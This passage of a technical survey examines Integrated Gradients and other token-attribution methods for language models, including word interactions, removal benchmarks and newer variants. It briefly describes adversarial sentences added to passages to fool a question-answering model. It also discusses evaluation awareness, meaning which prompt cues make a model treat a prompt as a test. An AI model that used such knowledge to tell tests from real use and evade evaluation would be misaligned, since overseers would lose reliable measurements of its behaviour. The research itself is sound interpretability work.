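The published scores for this choice of "first" are evidence of an interaction between inputs. The word "gold" scores 0.98, "most" scores −0.62, and an extra input that records matches between the question and the column names scores 1.96. All the scores add up to 0.99. Mudrakarta and colleagues define the explained output as a probability, which no input can change by more than 1 on its own. At least 0.96 of the 1.96 must therefore be a share of joint effects, presumably with the question words, but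 the scores do not show which words.

The third system found answers in passages of text. Jia and Liang had earlier devised an attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage without changing the correct answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such attacks, of which 508 fooled the system. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the added sentence contained a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 37% of the time when it didn't. For example, an attack on a question about Victoria's rank in Australia failed when the added sentence mentioned New Zealand, but worked once the sentence named Australia, which had a high score.

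In all three systems, researchers used the scores to decide where to look, then changed the text to get evidence. The second step is necessary because a model can depend on a word with a low score, as the exclusive or and minimum function examples showed. The attacks also do not establish how the words in a phrase work together. The phrase "in not a lot of words" lowers accuracy, but finding out whether "not" alone would do the same requires another run.

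### "Not bad" in two sentiment models

Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians (IH) to compare two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One was DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer that they fine-tuned on film reviews to a validation accuracy of 0.907. The other was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. They trained it from scratch to an accuracy of 0.82.

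DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" was negative. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

A positive word score for "not" would be consistent with DistilBERT treating "not" as positive wherever it appears. The positive pair score suggests that the effect of "not" depends on "bad", which word scores could not show. An analyst can check this without gradients by running DistilBERT on the sentence with "not" removed, with "bad" removed and with both removed.

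In "painfully funny", another example from DistilBERT, "painfully" has a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny". A third example is a review that uses several negative adjectives for the same film. Each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another. Janizek and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that one negative adjective is enough to make the prediction negative and each additional one changes it less.

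They say this reflects the structure of language, but the output scale can produce the same pattern. If two adjectives each lower the logit for "positive" by a fixed amount from a baseline of 0, regardless of the other, they have no interaction in logits but a positive one in probability, because once one has lowered the probability, the other lowers it by less. Positive interactions between adjectives are evidence of how the model combines words only if they also appear in logits.

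Janizek and colleagues chose these sentences as illustrations. They present the "not bad" example as one reason why DistilBERT outperforms the convolutional network, but one sentence cannot explain a gap of almost nine percentage points. Testing this explanation would require computing the interaction for every negated phrase in the validation set and checking whether the convolutional network's errors cluster where the interaction is missing. The sizes of the scores also need careful interpretation because IH puts part of each interaction in the self terms.

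### Predicting the response to changed facts

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tests more systematically whether the scores for one text can predict how the model will respond to altered versions of it. The altered versions are ordinary texts with different facts, whereas most tests use texts with missing words.

In one example, Ye and colleagues asked a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for question answering whether two films were both documentaries. The model correctly answered "yes". IG gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the passage, which suggests that the model compared the two films. Ye and colleagues then replaced one or both occurrences with "romance". The model still answered "yes" every time, so it had not made the comparison.

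The IG scores can be correct even if a reader of a standard IG display is likely to draw the wrong conclusion from them. They measure the change from a baseline, typically mask or padding tokens, to the word "documentary". Replacing "documentary" with "romance" is a different change, and a model's output may depend on having a film genre in that position but not on which genre it is. If the "romance" version were the baseline, completeness would guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts.

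Ye and colleagues turned this into a test with 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers require facts from several passages. Each question had four versions, and they counted the model as sensitive if its answer changed in at least one of them. For token methods, they summed the scores of the words that carried the compared property. For pair methods, they summed all pair scores involving those words. They predicted that the model would be sensitive if the sum exceeded a threshold.

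Ye and colleagues ran two further tests, with predictors suited to each. The first used "bridge" questions, which have two parts, such as asking what position is held by the woman who played a certain role. For each of 50 questions, they added two sentences that answered only the main part, to see whether the model was taking a shortcut. The second test used 276 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

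The table gives the best accuracy each method could reach at predicting the model's behaviour, in per cent, with AUC in brackets. An AUC of 50 is chance level.

| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's own confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
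| LIME, token scores | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP, token scores | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Archipelago, pair scores | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution, pair scores | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution, pair scores | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

Ye and colleagues' method, layer-wise attention attribution, has the highest accuracy on all three tests. Its advantage over IG is statistically significant on the yes/no and SQuAD questions but not on the bridge questions. With 50 yes/no questions, the difference between 84% and 72% is six questions. Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same questions they used to measure it, so all the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

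They conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than token scores. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the improvement comes from one pair method, Archipelago, and not from scoring pairs in general. On the yes/no questions, the other two pair methods did worse than IG, and Archipelago was only four points above always guessing the more common outcome.

The methods also measure different things. Attention passes information between a transformer's token positions through weighted links. Attention attribution applies the IG formula to these weights, scaling them from zero to their actual values. A link that carries one word's contribution can therefore have a high score even in a model that only adds up its words' contributions. The score does not measure the leftover joint effect that defines an interaction. Archipelago does, but it did worst on two of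 the three tests. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its inputs, which keep only a few words of the text and may make no sense as questions.

Attention weights in the upper layers depend on what the lower layers compute, so scaling the weights in all layers together along the path can distort the gradients for the lower layers. The layer-wise version by Ye and colleagues corrects this by scaling one layer at a time and letting the model compute the others as usual. This raised accuracy on the yes/no questions from 66% to 84%, a larger gain than the difference between IG and the best pair method.

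The predictor for yes/no questions also discards the pairing, because it adds up all the pair scores involving a given word to get one number per word. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing which words are paired helped prediction. It is equally consistent with the IG formula working better on attention weights than on embeddings.

In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a bridge question asked what government position a certain woman had held. The strongest link ran from "what government position" to "United States Ambassador" in the passage. A list of high-scoring words would have shown that both phrases mattered, but not that the model connected them. The link suggested that the model ignored the part of the question that identified the woman. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to "United States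 secretary".

Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and none of the methods revealed this. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had learned where answers tend to appear, which scores for words or pairs of words cannot show.

### Pairs of phrases in inference and fact-checking

In natural language inference, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Fact-checking has the same form, with evidence as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. These tasks should favour pair scores because the label depends on how the two texts relate. For example, "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking", but neither sentence is contradictory by itself.

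*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) examines which connections people use. It collects annotations for 7,071 examples from SNLI, an inference dataset, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Three annotators, who knew the correct label, linked phrases in the two texts as synonyms, antonyms, or a general and a more specific term. In the example above, they would link "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking".

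Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed the linked phrases and measured how much the probability of the predicted label dropped in six models from the BERT family. They compared this with removing a random phrase from each text, and with Part Phrase, which removed one annotated phrase and a random phrase from the other text. If only one of the two texts mattered to the model, Part Phrase could lower the probability as much as removing both human-annotated phrases.

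For short phrases, the models always relied more on the links that annotators considered decisive for a label, such as antonyms for a contradiction, than on random phrases. They also relied more on these links than on the Part Phrase comparison, except for entailment on SNLI. Longer phrases followed the same pattern for contradictory and neutral examples in SNLI, but on FEVER the random comparisons were mostly stronger. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long FEVER phrases contain a lot of irrelevant text. The models also relied more on links that all three annotators had marked.

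These results show that the models use many of the words that people consider decisive, but not that they use those words in combination. Removing "women" and "men" together removes each word's separate effect as well as any interaction. The Part Phrase comparison controls for one word but not for the separate effect of the other. Testing for an interaction would also require removing each phrase alone and comparing the two drops with the drop from removing both, a measurement missing from these results.

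Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to extract phrase pairs automatically. They grouped words into phrases by applying the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely connected groups in a network, to the attention weights between the two texts from one head in the top layer. Keeping only the top three pairs preserved the models' predictions better than keeping the random phrases did. But deleting the top pairs reduced the models' confidence much less than either comparison did. This suggests that either the extracted phrases or the rest of the text was often enough for a prediction.

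Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) later compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They tested versions of each format based on Shapley values, attention and IG, using two datasets (SNLI and FEVER) and two models (BERT-base and BART-base), for a total of 12 settings. For IG, the token-pair version was the layer-wise attention attribution of Ye and colleagues, and the phrase-pair version grouped those token pairs with the Louvain algorithm.

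A pair contains more words than a single token, which would give it an advantage in most tests. Sun and colleagues therefore let every format select the same number of distinct tokens for each example. They tested whether deleting the selected tokens changes the prediction (comprehensiveness), whether keeping only those tokens preserves it (sufficiency), and three further properties:

| Property | Best format | Comparison with a baseline |
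|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Single tokens in 7 of 12 settings, token pairs in 5 | Single tokens and phrase pairs always beat random selection; token pairs from IG mostly did not |
| Sufficiency | Phrase pairs in 7 settings, single tokens in 3 | Single tokens consistently beat random selection; both pair formats struggled to do so on FEVER |
| Agreement with human annotations | Token pairs and phrase pairs | Single tokens often scored below random selection |
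| Helping a second model predict the first model's answers | Phrase pairs in 9 settings | Up to 7.9 F1 points better than with no explanation |
| Concentration of the scores on a few items | Single tokens and phrase pairs, about equal | Token pairs were often worse than random selection |

Sun and colleagues conclude that phrase pairs outperform the other formats on most measures, but the evidence is divided on the two tests of the model's own behaviour. Single tokens beat random selection on both tests, so they are the safer choice for finding which words a prediction depends on. The token pairs derived from IG did worse than random words on comprehensiveness, although a related method had done best in the counterfactual tests of Ye and colleagues.

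The agreement with human annotations partly reflects how the test defines a correct answer. The reference tokens come from the annotated pairs of phrases, so they include every word in each phrase. A method that selects whole phrases has an advantage over one that selects "women" and "men", even if the model uses only those two words. Agreement also does not show why the model made its prediction, and comprehensiveness was lowest for the format that agreed best with people.

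Sun and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture to reproduce the first model's answers from text with the explanations inserted. Phrase pairs based on IG consistently helped it do so. Another network can evidently extract useful information from these pairs, but this does not show whether a person could.

The deletion tests ignore the pairing, as the yes/no predictor of Ye and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues broke pairs into sets of tokens before deleting or keeping them, to make the formats comparable. An explanation that linked "women" with "walking" and "men" with "running" would therefore get the same result as one with the correct links. The tests can measure whether a pair method selects good words, but not whether it matches them correctly.

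Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this comparison, so it does not add a second set of results. It also uses the phrase pairs in a new way, as prompts or steering signals for a model that explains its own uncertainty in fact-checking. Steering kept the explanations closer to the extracted pairs and made them more faithful to the model's uncertainty, but human raters found the prompted explanations more helpful. Sun suggests that fragmentary phrase pairs leave out context that people need.

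### Meta-attributions for instruction-tuned models

BERT-base and BART-base are small, and Sun and colleagues left out larger text-generating models because of the computation required. Baniecki and colleagues applied their meta-attributions to instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family. They started from AttnLRP rather than IG; AttnLRP is the form of relevance propagation they also used on the integer-adding transformer.

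AttnLRP requires less computation than IG. For a 100-token prompt, explaining one token's score with 32 masked inputs for each of the other 99 tokens takes 3,168 masked inputs. AttnLRP needs one backward pass for each masked input. IG with 50 steps would need 158,400 gradient calculations in total, and many more for a model that requires several hundred steps.

The same construction can be used with IG, but the AttnLRP results do not carry over. AttnLRP has no path from a baseline, and its scores need not add up to the change in output. A pair of tokens stands out in its meta-attributions when masking one token changes the other's AttnLRP score. Whether the same pair would stand out with IG depends on how IG divides the interaction, so finding out would require running both methods on the same prompts.

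Another demonstration in the paper, on a model that matches images with text, shows where pair scores may be useful for any tokenised text. One highlighted pair is "hydr" and "ant", the two tokens of "hydrant", neither of which refers to a hydrant on its own. Adding their scores gives the right total for the word because the sum includes both shares of their interaction, but a list of single tokens could rank the two far apart.

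### How researchers read the scores in 2026

Most current work with IG on language models uses only single-token scores. In their study of evaluation awareness, for example, Singh and Chaudhary used lists of top-scoring tokens to identify what leads a model to label a prompt as a test. Such a list can reveal a suspicious cue, as the scores on question words did for Mudrakarta and colleagues, but it does not show whether the label depends on one cue or several.

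Consider two imaginary models that respond to two cues in a prompt, such as lettered answer options and a request for a one-word answer. The output is 1 if the model treats the prompt as a test and 0 if it does not:

| Cues present | Model A: either cue is enough | Model B: both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| IG score of each cue when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |

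Model A computes x + y − xy and model B computes xy, where x and y are 1 if the corresponding cue is present. In both models, the gradient for each cue averages 0.5 along the path, so the token scores are identical. But making a test look like ordinary use would require removing only one cue for model B and both for model A. Running each model on the prompt with one cue removed would distinguish them, because model A would still output 1 and model B would output 0.

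*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* pools absolute token scores over segments of a model's written reasoning. Segments are easier to interpret than thousands of tokens, and if the analyst adds signed scores, a segment's total includes any interaction between its words. If the analyst takes absolute values first, the total no longer corresponds to the change in output. In the earlier model f, "not" scores 1 and "bad" scores −0.5, so the phrase has an absolute total of 1.5, although it changes the output by only 0.5.

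Even signed scores do not show interactions between segments. Suppose one segment states a wrong intermediate result and a later one corrects it. The mistake alone lowers the logit of the right answer by 2, the correction alone has no effect, and the two together leave the logit unchanged. The interaction is therefore +2. If IG splits it equally, the mistake scores −1 and the correction +1.

The two segments have the same absolute total, so a procedure that selects segments for training cannot use that total alone to identify which one contains the mistake. Signed scores separate them, but a reader could take the correction's score of 1 as its value on its own, when it is worth 2 after the mistake and nothing without it. Segment totals can also grow with length, because longer passages have more tokens, unless the analyst adjusts for this.

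A third use is to find out whether a model took its answer from a document in the prompt or from its training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a study of this in artificial settings where the model answers with retrieved documents. IG and attention were of little use for identifying the source, even though highlighted tokens can do well on tests of faithfulness. A method that traces a signal from inside the model back to the input tokens worked best, but it relies on a single attention head, was biased by position, and was less accurate on long documents.

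A high score for a word in the document does not show what the model would have answered without the document. If the baseline keeps the question and removes only the document, the scores add up to the document's effect on the output. Running the model once with the document and once without it is enough to calculate this total, so it needs no gradients. IG then estimates how the effect divides among the document's words.

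## Token-removal benchmarks and the competing diagnosis

Most comparisons of attribution methods on text remove the tokens that each method scores highest and measure how much the model's prediction changes. This test needs no planted rule, so researchers can run it on any model. The results have also supported a different diagnosis of IG's trouble with text, in which the trouble comes from the interpolated embeddings along the path and the baseline where it starts, and interactions between words play little part.

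### What removal tests measure

Three measures are common, and Sanyal and Ren define all of them in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. Each starts from p, the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text:

log-odds = ln(p without the top words / p on the full text)

comprehensiveness = p on the full text − p without the top words

sufficiency = p on the full text − p on the top words alone

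A benchmark averages log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency over many texts, often using the top 20% of words. Log-odds replaces these words with padding, while comprehensiveness deletes them. Suppose p is 0.9 on a full review, 0.5 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words. Log-odds is −0.59, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good ranking has low log-odds, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sanyal and Ren print the comprehensiveness formula with the subtraction reversed, but their results follow the version above.

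Removing several words at once also removes their interactions with each other and with the words that stay. The measures therefore respond to interactions, but they don't separate them from the words' individual effects, and the words to remove are chosen by their single-word scores.

The earlier models for "not bad", f = −0.5n − 2b + 3nb and g = n − 0.5b, have the same IG scores, although only f contains an interaction. IG ranks "not" first in both. Removing "not" lowers the output of f by 2.5 and that of g by 1, so the test distinguishes the models. But if both words are in the top group, removing the group lowers both outputs by 0.5, and the test no longer distinguishes the models.

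Comprehensiveness and sufficiency together come close to measuring an interaction. If both tests remove words in the same way, the interaction between the top words and the rest of the text is

comprehensiveness + sufficiency − (output on the full text − output with everything removed)

With "not" as the top word, this gives 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 3 for f and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for g. A benchmark could include this quantity with one more run per text, but Sanyal and Ren do not report it. It would still miss interactions between words within the top group, where "not" and "bad" would often both be.

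### A path that stays near real words

Sanyal and Ren object to the straight path because its intermediate points may lie far from any real word, so the gradients there may reflect behaviour that training never shaped.

Discretized IG builds a separate path for each word. It starts from the word and searches its nearest neighbours in the embedding space for an anchor word. Some of the anchor's coordinates will lie outside the range between the current word and the baseline, so the method moves them to just inside it. This keeps every coordinate moving steadily towards the baseline, and the adjusted anchor becomes the next point on the path. The method then repeats the search from the anchor word. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

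Discretized IG is still a path method, so apart from numerical error its scores add up to the change in output. For f, the scores total 0.5 on any path. A new path can change how much of the interaction goes to "not" and how much to "bad", as the curves in a square did earlier, but the reader still sees only each word's total.

Sanyal and Ren tested three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three sets of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), with padding as the baseline. For BERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 with IG to 0.292 with the first version of Discretized IG. In their own results, gradient times input had better sufficiency than their method for BERT on all three datasets, which contradicts their statement that their method beat all the others on every measure in eight of the nine settings.

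It is also unclear whether closeness to real words caused the improvement. The correlation between log-odds and average distance to the nearest word ranges from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine settings, with a mean of 0.32, and each correlation is based on only three methods. For BERT on SST2, the second version of the method stayed closer to real words than the first (average distance 0.173 against 0.249) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.272).

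For DistilBERT on IMDB, log-odds was −0.446 with IG and −0.878 with the best version of Discretized IG. Choosing each anchor at random from the entire vocabulary gave −0.834, about 90% of the improvement. On Rotten Tomatoes, random anchors gave about 65% of it. Sanyal and Ren reasonably take this as support for keeping the path near words, but it also suggests that the careful search for an anchor contributes little.

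Numerical error is a less likely explanation. Raising the number of IG steps from 10 to 300 cut the error in completeness from 8.1% to 0.7%, but log-odds got slightly worse, from −0.984 to −0.940.

### Moving one word at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) attributes the problem to IG fading all the words at once. The intermediate sentence may then mean something quite different from the original, even if each point lies close to a real word. Sequential IG moves only the word it is scoring and keeps the others at full strength. It also starts from the mask token instead of padding. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and may happen to lie close to some words, whereas models like BERT learn to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word.

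The tests follow the design of Sanyal and Ren. These are the results for BERT on SST2:

| Method | Log-odds, mask | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, mask | Comprehensiveness, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.235 |
| Discretized IG | −0.777 | 0.287 | 0.345 | 0.292 |
| Sequential IG | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 0.393 |

Sequential IG does best on all three measures here. Over all three models and datasets, there are 27 comparisons with IG from the mask baseline, and Sequential IG loses four of them:

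| Setting | Measure | IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Comprehensiveness | 0.441 | 0.404 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | Log-odds | −0.540 | −0.533 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | Comprehensiveness | 0.341 | 0.331 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | Sufficiency | 0.242 | 0.251 |

Most of these losses are small. With a padding baseline, Sequential IG beats IG in all 27 comparisons.

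Discretized IG beats IG in 25 of the 27 comparisons when the baseline is padding, which agrees with Sanyal and Ren's findings. When the baseline is the mask token, IG wins 26 of the 27. The apparent advantage of a path through real words therefore depended on a poor baseline, and replacing the baseline improved IG more than changing the path did. Bastings and colleagues had also found that the mask token helped IG locate planted words in BERT.

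Log-odds scores are probably not directly comparable between the two baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its results should not change. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in both sets of results, but its log-odds goes from −0.438 to −0.806, probably because the log-odds test switched its own replacement token along with the baseline. Comprehensiveness is safer for judging the effect of the baseline, and it shows the same reversal.

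Enguehard concludes that Sequential IG is robust to the choice between the mask and padding tokens. That holds for BERT on SST2, but for RoBERTa on IMDB, the method's comprehensiveness falls from 0.404 with the mask token to 0.291 with padding.

### A score that needs no gradients

Sequential IG has a simple interpretation that its formula hides. Write E for the embeddings of the sentence and E₋ᵢ for the same table with only token i replaced by the mask, whose embedding has entries μⱼ. The score of entry j is

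SIGᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ − μⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(E₋ᵢ + α(E − E₋ᵢ)) / ∂eᵢⱼ] dα

Only token i moves along this path, so completeness applies to that token by itself:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(E) − F(E₋ᵢ)

Before normalisation, Sequential IG's score for a word is the change in output from masking that word alone. Enguehard states this equation as a form of completeness. It also means that the score can be calculated without gradients. At 50 steps per word, a 25-word sentence requires 1,250 gradient calculations, whereas running the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked takes 26 runs. On one graphics processor, Sequential IG took about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT.

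Masking each word directly would also avoid integration error, with no step count to choose. For BERT on SST2, cutting Sequential IG from 50 steps to 10 lowered comprehensiveness from 0.392 to 0.373. Enguehard recommends 10 steps for long texts because the result is still better than the 0.352 that IG reaches with 250 steps. The comparison includes five other gradient-based methods but not direct masking, which is simpler.

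The equation also helps explain the good benchmark results. If a test removes one word and measures the drop in the explained output, the best choice is the word whose removal causes the largest drop, and Sequential IG calculates exactly that drop for each word. The actual tests remove about five words from a 25-word sentence and measure probabilities, so the ranking can go wrong when the words interact. Still, Sequential IG and the benchmark measure nearly the same thing, which puts methods that measure something else at a disadvantage.

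For f, the scores are 2.5 for "not" and 1 for "bad", the same as with gradient times input. Their total of 3.5 exceeds the actual change of 0.5 by 3, because both scores include the full interaction. In general, the total of the Sequential scores includes an interaction among k words k times.

An additive model, 2.5n + b, would have the same two scores as f, so Sequential IG does not show the interaction either. But the total has an excess of 3 for f and none for g or 2.5n + b. With only two words, this excess equals the interaction. In longer texts, it mixes many interactions, gives extra weight to those involving more words, and may be near zero because positive and negative interactions cancel.

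Enguehard measures this excess and treats it as an expected property of the method. For BERT on SST2 with 50 steps, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output is 4.82 for Sequential IG and 0.304 for IG. The gap for IG is a numerical error that more steps reduce, but Sequential IG would have a gap even with perfect integration. The published method then divides the scores by their overall size. If that means Euclidean length, the scores for f become 0.93 and 0.37. This division keeps the ranking but changes the units, so a reader can no longer compare the total with the change in output.

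The appendix also uses a function of two interchangeable words to claim that Sequential IG violates symmetry. This appears to be a mistake. If both words have the same embedding and swapping them never changes the output, masking the first has the same effect as masking the second, so their scores are equal. Sequential IG instead gives up completeness for the whole sentence.

### Early tokens in generative models

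Models that write text from left to right usually have no trained mask token, so studies of them often start IG from zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu and colleagues) argues that this starting point is the main problem. When α is small, every token is close to zero, and the input is far from anything the model was trained on. Transformers also tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, which is called an attention sink. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients at small α were concentrated on early tokens and were so large that they dominated the average. At intermediate α, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

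The evidence for this mechanism is a single example. When LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient highlighted "Columbia" in the text, while IG gave more weight to earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues consider "Columbia" the decisive word, which is plausible, but they judged this by the word's meaning.

Their broader benchmark covers six models with one to four billion parameters and two tasks with 1,000 passages each. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in IWSLT2017, the last word of an English translation that follows its German source. The test replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combines the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct word. More negative results are better.

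The alternatives to IG take gradients only at the actual input. Semantic Scope scores each token by the length of its gradient for the correct word's logit, the measure that did best on planted words in BERT. Fisher Scope measures a token's influence on the model's whole distribution over next words, and Temperature Scope measures its influence on how concentrated that distribution is.

| Model and task | IG | Gradient × input | Semantic Scope | Better of Fisher and Temperature |
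|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 |
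| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −1.20 |

In each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best of the older methods. The Scope did significantly better in ten of the twelve rows, one comparison was inconclusive, and IG won the last row. This procedure slightly favours the Scopes, because the best is picked from three Scopes but only two older methods, using the same passages as the test.

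Comparing IG with Semantic Scope is fairer because both explain the logit of the correct word, and the result is much closer. Semantic Scope is better in seven rows and IG in five, including all four Qwen rows. The broad advantage of the new methods on Qwen comes from Fisher and Temperature Scope, which explain a different quantity. IG's results are really poor only on LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B. On Qwen, IG and gradient times input are almost identical, as they were when Bastings and colleagues used a zero baseline on BERT. The low-α inputs do not seem to have made IG worse than gradient times input there.

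The results of this benchmark also depend on the replacement token. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens in place of zeros. IG was no longer the best method on translation with Gemma-3 4B, the one test it had won, scoring −0.42 compared with −0.48 for Temperature Scope. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, where IG had been far behind, every method now scored about −0.8, and removing random tokens scored −0.63. IG was clearly behind under both replacements only on LLaMA-3.2 3B, where it scored −0.77 with padding tokens, compared with −1.37 for Fisher Scope.

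Two details of the set-up may also have hurt IG. The benchmark used 20 steps, far fewer than the 500 or more that *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found necessary on similar models. If gradients change rapidly near zero, 20 steps will approximate that part of the integral poorly. The benchmark also scored each token by the length of its IG vector instead of the signed sum, so it tested a variant of IG that ignores direction and lacks completeness.

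A direct test of the diagnosis would be to leave out the low-α part of the path and check whether IG improves on the models where it did badly. The benchmark's steps start at α = 0.05, so its scores do not include the extreme case Liu and colleagues describe, at about 0.01. Even if the diagnosis is right, it concerns only which tokens IG ranks highest. Like IG, the Scopes give one number per token, and none of them shows which tokens work together.

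### A method that adds curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report a much larger gap. They argue that first-order methods miss nonlinear effects and propose a score that combines three quantities for each context token:

score = M × (βS + γI)

M is the share of the model's attention flow that runs from the token to the position of the predicted word. S measures curvature, using second derivatives of the predicted word's log-probability. I measures how much the distribution over next words changes when the token is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, β and γ, to 0.5.

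To show that IG can fail, they use ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The output is 0 all along the path, so IG has no change in output to divide and gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output. The example shows that IG does not measure the response to changes beyond the input, but it does not show that the scores are wrong.

Their main alignment test uses 2,000 constructed passages. Each joins part of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, such as where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. The metric adds up the scores on the marked evidence in the science passage and subtracts the scores on the story:

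| Model | IG | HETA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | −0.34 | 4.80 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −0.28 | 5.10 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | −0.41 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.31 | 4.65 |

These values do not fit the metric's definition. Pramanik and colleagues say they normalise the scores to sum to one over each passage. All three parts of the HETA score are zero or positive, so no token can have a negative score. The evidence can therefore receive at most 1, and the metric must lie between −1 and 1. A value of 5.10 is possible only on some other scale. If that scale were the same for every method, HETA would still rank first, but the size of its lead would have no clear meaning. For example, on a percentage scale, HETA's 4.80 would mean that the evidence received 4.8 percentage points more of the total than the story did.

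A high value on this metric would also not show that the model used the evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and the benchmark kept those on which they agreed. These tokens identify where the answer is in the text. The model under test might already have known the answer, in which case there would be little reason to expect a faithful method to favour the science passage.

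Pramanik and colleagues also ran perturbation tests, which alter the input according to the scores and measure how the output distribution shifts. On one measure, HETA scored 10.3 and IG 1.87 with GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word associations. HETA has an advantage here because its KL part already measures such a shift for each token. This cannot explain the entire gap, since in an ablation with GPT-J the KL part alone averaged 2.23 and the full method 9.78. However, the ablation figures are not directly comparable with the main results, in which HETA averages only about 7.8 with GPT-J over the three datasets.

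HETA's use of the Hessian suggests that it might detect interactions, as Integrated Hessians does, and Pramanik and colleagues say that the curvature term captures them. Whether it does depends on which of their two definitions applies. The Hessian H consists of one block for each pair of tokens. A block on the diagonal contains the second derivatives within a single token's embedding, and the other blocks contain the derivatives that link two tokens. The main text estimates the curvature term for token i with random vectors r:

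Sᵢ ≈ average of ‖Πᵢ H (Πᵢ r)‖₁

Here Πᵢ selects the embedding of token i. Because it appears on both sides of H, only the diagonal block for token i remains, and every block that links token i with another token drops out. As written, this term measures curvature within a token. In the model f, where each word is a single number, both second derivatives of this kind are zero, so the term is zero for "not" and "bad" even though they interact. It is also zero for both words in g, where they don't.

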